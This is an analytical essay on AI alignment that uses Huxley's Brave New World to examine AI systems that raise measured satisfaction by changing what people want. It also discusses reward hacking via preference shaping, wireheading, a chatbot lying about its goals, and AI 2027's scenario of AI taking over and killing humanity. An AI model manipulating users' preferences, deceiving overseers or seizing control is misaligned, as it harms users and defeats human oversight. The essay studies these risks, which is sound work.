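# Brave New World and AI that satisfies people by changing what they want

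## Brave New World as a test case for AI goals

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a satirical novel about a world government that keeps its citizens content by making them want only what it gives them. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend, have used that society, or its logic, to test possible goals for AI. Suppose engineers build a very capable system and set it to make people happy, win their approval, or give them what they ask for. The system could do this by changing the world to suit people, or by changing what people want. Huxley's World State does the latter, with results that look excellent on most of the obvious measures. A goal for AI that would count the World State as a success therefore needs to be either fixed or defended, and a few readers are willing to defend it.

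### How the World State makes people content

The story opens in a London hatchery in the year 632 of a calendar that counts from Henry Ford. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and prepare each one for a caste, from Alphas at the top down to Epsilons, who do the simplest work. They can split a single lower-caste egg into up to ninety-six identical twins. They give lower-caste embryos too little oxygen, to stunt their brains, because, one technician says, Epsilons don't need human intelligence. Embryos bound for the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels and are exposed to hard X-rays in the cool ones, which gives them a horror of cold. Other staff will later teach them to love heat. The Director of the hatchery tells his students that this is "the secret of happiness and virtue—liking what you've got to do".

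The second of the State's three means, after manufacture for a role, is conditioning in childhood. In one scene, nurses set roses and picture books before a group of eight-month-old Deltas, the caste just above Epsilons. The babies crawl towards them, squealing with pleasure, and the head nurse sets off a siren and then an electric shock. Two hundred repetitions will leave them with a lifelong hatred of books and flowers. The State has an obvious reason to keep workers away from books, but its reason for the flowers is economic. About a century earlier, it had taught the lower castes to love nature so that they would use transport to reach the countryside. They did, but they consumed nothing else there, because nature is free. The State now teaches them to hate the country but love country sports, which require elaborate equipment.

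The State completes its conditioning with sleep-teaching. A voice from under the pillow tells sleeping Beta children how glad they are to be Betas, 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. The Director boasts that such suggestions become the adult mind that "judges and desires and decides". This detail matters most for the comparison with AI because the State has shaped both what people want and the judgement they might have used to object.

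The third means is soma, a drug without unpleasant after-effects that citizens take for whatever grief, anger or boredom the other two don't prevent. When a crowd of Deltas riots, police spray soma vapour over them and play a recorded plea to be happy and good. Two minutes later the rioters are kissing one another.

Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, defends the World State in conversation with "the Savage", a man who grew up reading Shakespeare on a reservation outside the system. Mond says people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". He admits that the State gave up serious art, free science and religion for this happiness, and he agrees that *Othello* is better than the popular entertainments. Mond himself gave up a promising career in physics. When the Savage objects that the citizens' pleasures degrade them, Mond asks by what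 standard. A happy, hard-working, goods-consuming citizen is perfect by the World State's standard, so anyone who calls him degraded needs a different one. The Savage ends by claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what that right includes, such as cancer, typhoid and torture, and tells him he is welcome to it.

Five features of this society make it a useful test: people report high satisfaction, their wants match the supply because the State adjusted those wants, they sincerely approve of the arrangement when asked, the arrangement lasts, and someone intends all of it. The general term *Huxleyan outcome* requires only the first four. It means a stable state in which people are content because something has fitted their wants to what they get.

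The World State is a less pure example of a system that maximizes happiness than its reputation suggests. Its citizens are not fully content, since they still need soma, and its government does not try to make them as happy as possible. Mond withholds thousands of labour-saving inventions, partly because he believes extra leisure would make workers restless and partly because every change threatens stability. A system that maximized happiness would have no reason to stop where he does. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Huxley, Aldous* goes further and calls the motives of those in power self-serving. The novel is more ambiguous, since Mond says he gave up his own happiness to serve other people's, but he plainly ranks order above any citizen's welfare.

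### What AI systems are told to increase

An AI system's *target* is whatever its developers train it or tell it to increase. In the classic set-up, they write the target as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a score to each action or outcome. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) calls such a function a meticulous description of some combination of goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects in the article that nobody can list and weight every goal and exception correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

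For systems that deal with people, developers often use people's reactions as the score. Chatbots are commonly trained by having human raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers raters will like, and developers then train the chatbot further to give answers with higher predicted ratings. Companies that run video and news feeds do something similar with clicks and viewing time. Chatbot developers now use other signals too, such as whether code passes its tests, but human approval remains a natural target for any task where the only available test of success is whether somebody was pleased. Here, *measured satisfaction* means any recorded sign of being pleased that is used as a score.

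Happiness, approval, stated preferences and fulfilled preferences are easy to confuse. Suppose a man plans to move to Madrid in June and asks an AI tutor to improve his Spanish. His happiness is how he feels during and after the lessons, and his approval is the rating he gives the tutor. His stated preference is what he said at the start, that he wants to speak Spanish by June. That preference is fulfilled if he can speak it in June, whatever he feels and whatever rating he gave. Easy, flattering lessons would make him happier and raise the rating but leave him unable to speak Spanish, while hard lessons might do the reverse. Over many friendly conversations, the tutor might also lead him to think that Madrid was never a good idea. He would then be happy, rate the tutor highly and have no unfulfilled wish to speak Spanish. This is *preference shaping*, a change in what a person wants, whether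 or not anyone intended it.

The World State does well on all four of the same measures. Epsilons feel good, praise their lot, say they want the work they have, and get to do it. So replacing happiness with preferences as the goal, the usual first fix, does not rule out Huxley's society. Mond already boasts that people get what they want, and on the novel's own terms he is mostly right.

### Which features an AI case would share

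The society in *Brave New World* has high measured satisfaction, which is also the target of many AI systems. The novel's society fits people's wants to what it supplies, and an AI system could do the same if changing people raised its score more easily than serving them. The people it changed would then be the ones rating it, so they would approve of it.

It is less certain that an AI service that shapes its users' wants would be stable. The World State holds itself together by banning books, using gas-masked police and exiling misfits to islands. An AI service has none of these, but retraining might work as well if developers keep training the system on tastes it helped to form. Users' friends, rival products and bad days could also break that loop. The novel doesn't help to decide which outcome is more likely.

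AI can narrow what people want without a ruler like Mond. No one at an AI company has to want contented, narrowed users, and the system doesn't need that goal either. Training only has to reward whatever raises the score. The lack of intent makes the AI case less sinister but in one respect worse. Mond has read the books he forbids, keeps a Bible in his safe, and can state precisely what the citizens have lost. If nobody planned the change, there might be nobody who understands the loss as he does.

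The other large difference is that AI systems mostly influence adults, who already have wants. The World State starts conditioning people before birth, and even then it has to train babies out of liking roses. Adults can say beforehand what they want and whether they would welcome a change in it, which gives critics of an AI system a baseline that critics of the World State could not get from a Delta. Adults' existing wants also make them more resistant to influence. Huxley's plot doesn't support the idea that an adult with other loyalties would eventually be won over. The Savage arrives in London with his wants already formed, never becomes content, and hangs himself.

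### Writers who name the novel, and writers who do not

Several well-known writers on AI make the Huxleyan argument with examples other than Brave New World, and writers who cite the novel draw quite different lessons from it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, discussed *Brave New World* in an argument about biotechnology. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, was answering the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had cited the novel as a picture of where technical mastery over human nature must end, with man as a contented cow. Bostrom agrees that the World State is a dreadful place, static, totalitarian and caste-bound, but denies that it shows what happens when people enhance themselves. Its rulers use technology to "deliberately cripple moral and intellectual capacities", which is the opposite of enhancement.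 His remedy is to let individuals, rather than would-be world controllers, decide about their own bodies and their own children. He thus uses the novel to defend autonomy, in the sense of protection from choices that someone else imposes. His argument doesn't address what an AI should maximize. He mentions AI only briefly, saying that anyone who means to launch a superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative.

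Bostrom's remedy of free choice fits a world with controllers better than one without them. The State, as Bostrom himself notes, conditions its citizens not to desire independence. A citizen raised this way and then given full freedom of choice would presumably choose soma, because freedom to choose protects only the wants a person still has.

Bostrom's later *Deep Utopia* asks what would be left to live for once technology had solved every practical problem. Smith, a blogger for The Times of Israel, reads it as building on *Island* (1962), Huxley's utopian counterpart to *Brave New World*.

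An essay on the site Live in the Future applies the novel to AI. It argues that the public and politicians picture an AI whose own goals conflict with human ones, as in the Terminator films, and overlook the danger Huxley saw, a population engineered for contentment. The essay uses the novel to argue against treating users' satisfaction as a sign that an AI is safe. This is a fair correction to a debate about rebellious machines, but it understates the coercion in the book. The essay holds that the World State does not impose its order by force and has no apparatus for punishing dissent, yet the state conditions infants with electric shocks and exiles people who keep dissenting. An AI that produced contentment through conversation alone would be gentler than anything in the novel and harder to object to.

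*Thoughts on Re-reading Brave New World* (2021), a forum post, tests the World State as a goal by recalling a debate with an economist who held that the book describes a utopia. She argued that this society has reached the victory condition because everyone is happy in the place that conditioning prepared them for, and even the few who cannot fit in go to islands where they can live among other misfits. The post replies that people who report high levels of happiness may still not be flourishing "under any reasonable definition", and that a life without aspiration, struggle, family, romance or art sounds like purgatory at best.

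The author also calls the economist's position a straw man, but someone does hold it, and it is consistent. It follows if happiness is the only thing that matters and the citizens really are happy, at least until somebody describes a happier society. The reply about flourishing relies on a second standard, as Mond said any such reply must, and the author supports that standard only by pointing to what is missing. The exchange does show that anyone defending happiness as a target would have to say that the shocks, the oxygen starvation and the ban on Shakespeare were acceptable harms, or not harms at all.

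Commenters on the post disagreed in other ways. One would call the society neither utopia nor dystopia, because most people are happy but nobody is trying to raise average happiness, and people still die. This commenter is applying the economist's own standard, and the objection would disappear if an AI ran the society more efficiently. The author replies that how individuals experience a society is different from what the society can accomplish, and that the World State fails on the second count. Another commenter proposes the achievement of human potential as an axiom and declines *wireheading*, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. A third hated the book and thought its economy, its science and its characters' behaviour made no sense. The author mentions AI in only one line of the post, asking whether a superintelligence would bother to make people docile with sleep-teaching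 and soma or would simply keep a boot on their faces. In that question, contentment is a means of control for a machine with other goals, which is a different problem from that of a machine whose only goal is to please people.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) imagines a society close to the World State but run by a "benevolent dictator", a superintelligence that governs the Earth for human benefit. The AI works from a subtle and complex definition of flourishing, because its designers foresaw that maximizing self-reported happiness might lead it to put everyone on a morphine drip. It divides the planet into sectors for learning, art, religion, pleasure and so on, and people may move between them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which summarizes the book's scenarios for the Future of Life Institute, describes this one as a society in which an AI enforces strict rules and the public mostly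 thinks this is a good thing.

The passage supports rejecting reported happiness as a target, but it doesn't draw on Huxley. Tegmark instead uses a Julian Barnes novel and an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, both about people who come to regret always getting what they want. His citizens also differ from Huxley's because the AI has given them almost everything without changing what they want, so some remain discontented. Some wish for more freedom to shape their society but keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. Many find their lives pleasant but pointless. Mond's system would have removed this discontent by changing what people want.

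Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argues against happiness as the sole aim in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He values art, science, love, freedom and friendship for themselves, with none reducible to the others, and wants a life that is actually complicated, not one that only feels complicated. He pictures the alternative as a pleasure centre in a vat. A wiki article on his *Fun Theory*, an attempt to say what a good future would contain, also argues from wireheading, and adds a point that critics of the World State need. It says people can reasonably give up some of their present values, such as bloodlust, if they wish on reflection to be rid of them. The person's own considered judgement therefore determines which changes of wants are acceptable. This is the root of the proposal to give an AI *idealized preferences* as its target, meaning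 what people would want if they were better informed, more rational and had time to think. Support for that proposal comes more from this line of argument, with wireheading as its warning, than from anyone who invokes Huxley by name.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles for AI design. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell explains elsewhere that the uncertainty is meant to make machines more deferential and easier to control, because a machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let people correct it. Taken literally, though, the principles give little reason to object to the World State. A machine that watched Deltas would learn from their behaviour that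 they like country sports and dislike roses, and would find both preferences already satisfied. A further requirement is needed to rule out creating preferences and then satisfying them.

*Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, reports that he asks whether it could ever make sense for a person who prefers A to B to choose to become someone who prefers B. The review warns that machines may change people's preferences to make the machines' own goals easier to meet. Its examples are online engagement and recommendation engines, and it does not discuss Huxley.

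### The objection to fictional evidence

Yudkowsky also wrote the standard warning against arguing about AI from fiction, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that whenever he raises the subject of advanced AI, people bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. *Brave New World* is not among his examples, but most of what he says applies to it.

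A novelist has to pick one outcome and describe it in detail, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance. The novel's readers therefore absorb many separate assumptions under one short name. Yudkowsky measures this problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Singling out the scenario of *The Matrix*, one possibility in roughly 10^30, takes about a hundred bits, and people who start from the film lack the 98 or so bits that would make it worth considering at all. The story also narrows the discussion. People who begin with robot armies ask who would win and never ask what other kinds of mind one could build. They do not exactly believe the film, but they reason from it as if it were a historical case.

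The objection is decisive against *Brave New World* as a prediction. The World State combines a single world government, bottled embryos, castes, sleep-teaching and a perfect drug, and evidence that AI systems can shift people's opinions makes that combination barely more likely. The book also contains a trap of the kind Yudkowsky describes, because it invites readers to treat invented events as evidence. Mond defends the caste system by describing an experiment in which the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. Within six years, a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. He cites another experiment in which a four-hour working day in Ireland brought only unrest and a higher consumption of soma. Nobody in the novel offers any other data for the claim that people are better off fitted to their work, and Huxley made up both experiments. If readers come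 away feeling that Mond has a point about human nature, that shows Huxley's skill as a writer. Huxley encouraged the predictive reading in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), where he examined how far the novel was coming true, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says he did his own book a disservice by it.

The objection has much less force when the novel serves as a counterexample. The claim that a society is good whenever its members are satisfied covers every possible society, so a single possible society that is bad even though its members are satisfied refutes it, however improbable that society is. Philosophers often use invented cases this way. Whether any AI system would bring about such a society is a separate question that takes models and measurements to answer.

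Even this counterexample needs careful handling, because Huxley made his contented society repellent in other ways. He gave its people damaged brains, ugly uniforms and idiotic films, and showed them through the eyes of a man who finds them repulsive. Readers may therefore be recoiling from the castes or the poisoned embryos rather than the contentment. This is plausible given Bostrom's diagnosis that the real offence is the deliberate crippling of people's minds. A cleaner test would leave everyone's intelligence alone, remove the police and the castes, and change only what people want, in a way that none of them noticed or minded. That case is also much closer to what an AI system trained on approval might do, and it is much harder to judge.

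## Why maximizing satisfaction can favour changing people

The argument that a system built to satisfy people may end up changing them has four premises:

1. How satisfied people are depends both on what the world is like and on what they want.
2. Changing what people want can cost less than changing the world to suit them.
3. A capable optimizer, meaning a system that is good at finding ways to raise its score, takes the cheaper route.
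4. Nothing in the score counts against changing people.

If all four are true, an AI whose target is satisfaction will change people wherever that is the easier way to raise the score, counting time, effort, money and the risk of failure. The argument leaves open whether anyone will build such a system and whether the changes would last.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for wants, because a want and the world can be made to match by changing either one. It also holds for pleasure. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites neuroscientists who think that no sensation is pleasant in itself and that certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to it. A machine could therefore increase pleasure by improving what people experience or by making their brains add more gloss. The other premises are easier to doubt. Persuasion does little to reduce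 hunger, an AI may not be an optimizer in the required sense, and developers can choose a score that takes changes to people into account.

### A person with ten wishes

A made-up example shows how the premises combine and why the exact score matters. Suppose a person has ten wishes and an AI has 100 units of effort to use. Meeting a wish takes 20 units and removing one takes 5. If the AI only meets wishes, it can meet five. If it instead removes seven wishes and meets the other three, it uses 95 units (35 on removal and 60 on the rest). When the score is the share of current wishes met, the second plan gets 100% and the first gets 50%. If the score counted all ten original wishes, the second plan would get only 30%, and the first would still get 50%.

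| Wishes removed | Budget left | Wishes met | Share of remaining wishes met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 95 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 70 | 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 65 | 3 | 100% |
| 9 | 55 | 1 | 100% |

Removing a single wish lowers the score, because it uses up money that would have paid for the fifth wish. An AI that tried one small change at a time would stop there, but one that planned several steps ahead would reach 100%. Removing nine wishes and meeting one also scores 100% and costs only 65. An AI that preferred to save money would choose that plan, so this score doesn't guarantee that even the three wishes are kept.

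Removing a wish can take less of the AI's budget than fulfilling it and still not raise the share of wishes satisfied. Suppose the AI has a budget of 100 for ten wishes and can grant wishes in part. Fulfilling a wish uses 20, and removing one uses 10. If the AI removes *r* wishes, it has 100 − 10*r* left for the other 10 − *r*. That is 10 per wish, enough to fulfil half of each, so the score stays at 50% however many wishes the AI removes. Removal raises the share only if it uses less than 10 per wish, which is the budget divided by the number of wishes. With a budget of 200, the AI could fulfil all ten wishes and would gain nothing by removing any.

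Developers can also change the result by defining the target differently. If the score is the number of wishes met, or the share of the original ten that are met, granting five wishes beats granting three and removing the rest. If the score is wishes met minus wishes unmet, removing wishes scores higher again, by three to zero. Counting the wishes met also has a weakness, because the AI could add wishes. If giving the person a trivial wish used 5 units of the same budget and granting it used 1, the AI could score 16 and ignore everything the person wanted at the start.

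### From smiling faces to rewired desires

Much of the early argument was about a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for AI because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted machines to love people instead. Developers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had done to cause it. Hibbard did see a danger in reducing those values to a single number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. This works like removing wishes, since an average also rises when the low scores disappear.

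Yudkowsky also objected to the rest of the proposal, writing on a mailing list in 2003 that a bliss drug would satisfy Hibbard's target, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would not take such shortcuts. It would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He added that he loves the happy sound of his wife's voice but has never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. When Yudkowsky later imagined a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces, Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the idea contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human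 face.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that an AI could tell human smiles from molecular smileys and still count both as smiles. If its training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smileys, a rule that includes the smileys fits the pictures just as well as one that excludes them. The AI can't tell from the pictures which rule the people who chose them had in mind. He then supposed that Hibbard had a perfect smile detector and argued that the plan would still fail. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the plan would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would take a person's face and "wire it into a permanent smile".

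Of the two failures, only the drug leads towards *Brave New World*. An AI that makes mannequins misidentifies happiness, so better recognition would help. But even a perfect detector of happiness would give a drugged person the highest score, because that person really is happy. Hibbard's model of what goes with happiness doesn't rule out drugging people either, because it describes a world in which drugs tend to lead to misery, whereas Huxley's soma has no unpleasant after-effects.

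Hibbard eventually accepted this part of the criticism, admitting in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that his original proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. His example is a machine that earns rewards by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that it keeps getting rewards whether it helps or not.

The philosopher David Chalmers had already described the same danger for values in general in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes two ways of giving an AI human values. It could value the things people value, such as science, peace and justice, or it could value the fulfilment of people's values, whatever those are. The first kind of AI might compete with people for the same things. With the second kind, he says, developers need to avoid an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". For example,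 an AI that valued the fulfilment of people's wishes might gain by talking them out of caring about science if research was expensive, while an AI that valued science for its own sake would gain nothing by doing so. Chalmers gives the warning in one sentence and doesn't explain why an AI would change people's values.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an AI that can reshape matter, does exactly what its goals specify, and has the goal of satisfying human desires. By satisfaction they mean that the desired things really happen, so deceiving people would not count. Even so, they think the AI could probably achieve more satisfaction by rewiring people to feel maximal satisfaction "while lying quietly on the ground" than by running a planet-wide utopia for people as they are. One reason is that people's preferences are incoherent. If somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea,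 no drink will satisfy all three preferences, and the AI would do better to rewrite them. The other reason is that people's desires conflict. If two people both want to win the same election, one of them has to lose, but they could both be satisfied if the AI rewired them to want only to lie on the ground.

In the example of the ten wishes, a large enough budget made removal pointless. But no budget can fulfil incoherent or conflicting wishes, so even an immensely rich AI could raise its score by changing them. It is less clear how far the AI would go, since removing the conflicts might take only small changes to a few wants. Muehlhauser and Helm reach the outcome of people lying on the ground by adding that the AI would pick whichever desire was easiest for it to satisfy. They end by recommending idealized preferences as a goal. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* is one such proposal.

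### Hibbard's two repairs

Hibbard's own attempt to fix the problem, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), has two stages. The first agent only observes, and learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second agent acts. It scores a possible future by using the model of each person to rate their life in that future from 0 to 1, then combining the ratings. Hibbard noticed that the second agent would have a reason to alter people's *utility functions*, the rules by which they assign value to outcomes, to make them easier to satisfy.

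The first version of the score rates a person's future life by the standards that person will have in that future. This can be written as *u*<sub>later</sub>(future life), and the agent can raise it by changing either the life or the standards. Hibbard replaces it with *u*<sub>now</sub>(future life), where *u*<sub>now</sub> stands for the person's present standards. A model of the present person explores a simulation of the future and rates it by those standards, so the agent can't raise the score by changing future standards. In the ten-wishes example, this is like scoring every plan against the original list.

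His second repair is to count only the ratings of people who exist when the agent's designers switch it on, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please. If the target were instead an average over everyone alive at the time, an AI could raise it by adding contented people, without changing anyone who already exists.

The repairs remove the reward for changing people, but they don't add a penalty for it. If altering some people helped the agent get what most people now want, for instance by making a stubborn minority stop objecting, doing so could still raise its score. Protecting present standards also protects bad ones. An agent that began work in the World State would take a Delta's hatred of flowers as its starting point. Hibbard notes that the modelled person only imagines a future life instead of living it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical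 conditions for a utility function. He also thinks the agent should relearn people's values and update the list from time to time, to account for changes in people and new births, but he sees a risk in letting the score evolve. Each update could include wants that the agent had helped to form. Later models with changing reward functions treat this problem formally.

### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the wider problem well known as *perverse instantiation*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines this as an AI doing what people ask when the request is "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways". An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes several of Bostrom's examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces. If it is told to do so without directly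 interfering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves them on.

Adding prohibitions one by one is a poor way to stop this. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains that each one blocks a single path to a higher score, and the system keeps searching for others. If its developers forbid drugs, it may stimulate pleasure centres directly. He quotes Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about those others. Hibbard's first repair is better than a ban on drugs because it prevents the system from raising its score by lowering people's standards, even by methods nobody has thought of.

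Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) applied the argument to existing recommendation engines, which can get more clicks by making their users more predictable. They can do this without the electrodes or galaxy-sized powers of earlier examples. The result is also less like *Brave New World*, because users can be predictable without being contented, for example if they reliably click on whatever makes them angry.

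### Easily pleased beings in two accounts from 2025

In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, AI systems have taken over most decisions by 2029, and people live on a luxurious basic income. Those who are still scared or unhappy can post angry complaints that nobody heeds or enjoy "hyper-entertainment", and most choose the entertainment. This contented population resembles Huxley's society for a short time, but the AI isn't trying to make people happy. It is waiting until it can safely get rid of them, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Later it keeps human-like creatures engineered to approve of what it does, which AI 2027 compares to corgis bred from wolves. They sit in imitation offices, read reports of the AI's activities and excitedly approve of everything, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

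*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. One of its examples is a chatbot named Mink. A review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in Scene Wiki's *mink* entry, raises the possibility that Mink "really wants perfect optimized partners" and will lie about it. Designed partners would meet such a system's goal more reliably than human users do.

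Both accounts therefore support the idea that an AI could most easily satisfy a drive for approval or good conversation with beings made for the purpose. They give much less support to the idea that it would change existing people, because an AI that can make its own approvers has little reason to alter humans, who are complicated and may resist. For a Huxleyan outcome, the AI's score must depend on actual people, or the AI could replace them, and it must be based on whatever those people come to want, or changing them would gain nothing. Ratings from human users fit this description fairly well, since they come from real people and reflect what those people think at the time.

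### Objections to the premises

Hibbard's reply about the smiley faces has become more persuasive with time. Today's chatbots understand that someone who asks for happiness doesn't mean electrodes, and developers can describe what they want in ordinary language, so some of Yudkowsky's worries about conveying a concept look dated. But Soares argues that understanding a goal is different from having it. People know that sexual pleasure evolved to promote reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the point to an AI that examines its own goals, which it would judge by the preferences it already had. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would notice that wanting this leads to very tall cheesecakes, and would see nothing to correct.

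That reply shows that an AI can understand what people mean without having good goals. Developers may still be able to train a system to pursue what it understands people to mean, and in many everyday tasks they seem to manage it. The objection is also weaker for changed wants than for misread instructions. A man whose tutor has talked him out of moving to Madrid is satisfied in the ordinary sense, so an AI could fully understand the instruction "satisfy people" and still choose to talk him out of it. It would also need to know, and care, whether he would have accepted the change, which the instruction doesn't cover.

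Another objection is that present models are not simple maximizers. Muehlhauser and Helm exclude the learning systems of their own day from the argument because such a system's only goal is its own reward. It might take over its reward signal directly, which could be even easier than changing people. Developers use scores to adjust a chatbot during training, but in an ordinary conversation it usually has no score to raise. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals.

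Even so, training is itself a search for behaviour that scores well, and whether it finds ways of influencing people depends partly on how the search works. AI 2027 describes the usual training method as a local search, which makes small tweaks and can get stuck before it reaches a much better solution. In the table of the ten wishes, a local search would stop at once, because removing the first wish lowers the score. If the AI could partly grant wishes, each removal would raise the score a little, and the search would keep removing wishes until it reached the highest score. So weak optimizers are safer only when the first steps towards changing people don't raise the score.

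The cost of changing people is the easiest premise to attack. The figure of 5 for removing a wish was invented, and nobody knows the real figure for adults. It would have to include failed attempts, users who leave, and the consequences of regulators or journalists finding out. Even AI 2027 does not assume that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. In its scenario, the AI wins people over by ordinary lobbying and by giving better advice than anyone else, although suspicious people do become less wary after long conversations with it.

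This objection is strong against sudden changes such as brain surgery, which people would notice and fight, but weaker against slow changes that they enjoy. One system can talk to millions of users, so the effort of finding what works is spread across all of them. Someone whose tastes have shifted gradually may also have no complaint. Yudkowsky's point about a weak AI applies too, because an AI that serves people well while changing them is hard might act differently once it becomes easy. But slow change has less certain results, and rival influences have more time to undo it. The premise is only that changing wants *can* be easier than satisfying them, which is surely true of some wants, though it would take measurements to show how many.

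### A route that nobody intends

The argument so far has required a system whose target is satisfaction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of what shapes their wants without any such system, and without any AI seeking power. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions also need people. Workers' pay equals about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so a business generally has to please people who earn wages.

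If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that don't, and less money goes to workers, who then have less influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might notice and still fail to stop it, because the usual remedies depend on one another. Voters could ask the state to protect their economic position, for example, but the companies replacing them would have more and more money to influence the state and public opinion.

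Culture is the part that bears most directly on wants. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and values as things that compete to spread. Until now these have needed human hosts, which limited the harm they could do, since communities that adopted ruinous habits tended to lose out to others. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on culture themselves. AI could also speed up the search for whatever exploits human weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so people's preferences could drift far without any human or machine having chosen the direction. Competition plays the same role here as the optimizer in the four-premise argument, and correcting the target of any single AI would not stop it.

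Each of these steps is plausible, but several are uncertain. As long as AI systems make films, songs and companions for people, people still have some say in what spreads. It is also unclear whether people would be content. In the milder version, they are prosperous and have AI friends, mentors and therapists, but little influence over where society goes. In the harsher version, AI outbids people for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs, which is close to the opposite of Huxley's society.

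The World State conditions its Epsilons to like their work because it needs them to do it. Institutions that no longer needed people would lose that motive for keeping them content. They might still keep people content if discontented people caused trouble and contentment took few resources to provide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that it might take few. Even in their harsher version, they expect some goods to stay abundant, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind.

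## Formal models of AI that influences the preferences it serves

Hibbard's first repair, which scores a person's future life by their present standards, assumes those standards are the right ones. But people's preferences change with or without AI, so a designer must decide which of a person's preferences over time should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model in which designers must make this choice explicitly. They compared eight ways of making it and found that each either rewards influence people might object to or leaves the AI with very little to do.

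### A model in which the person changes too

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over the *horizon*, the number of steps the AI takes into account. The reward function stays the same, so this model cannot represent someone whose preferences change.

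The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's evaluative state, written θ (theta). It includes anything that affects how the person judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The model has five parts:

- *S*, the states the world can be in
- Θ, the evaluative states the person can be in
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s′* and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action *a* in state *s* with the person in θ
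- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that the person would give the step if they were in evaluative state θ

The fourth part lets one action change both the world and the person. The fifth lets a person in one state judge what happens to them in another. For example, a sober man can say how a barman should treat him when he is drunk, and he may say something different once he is drunk.

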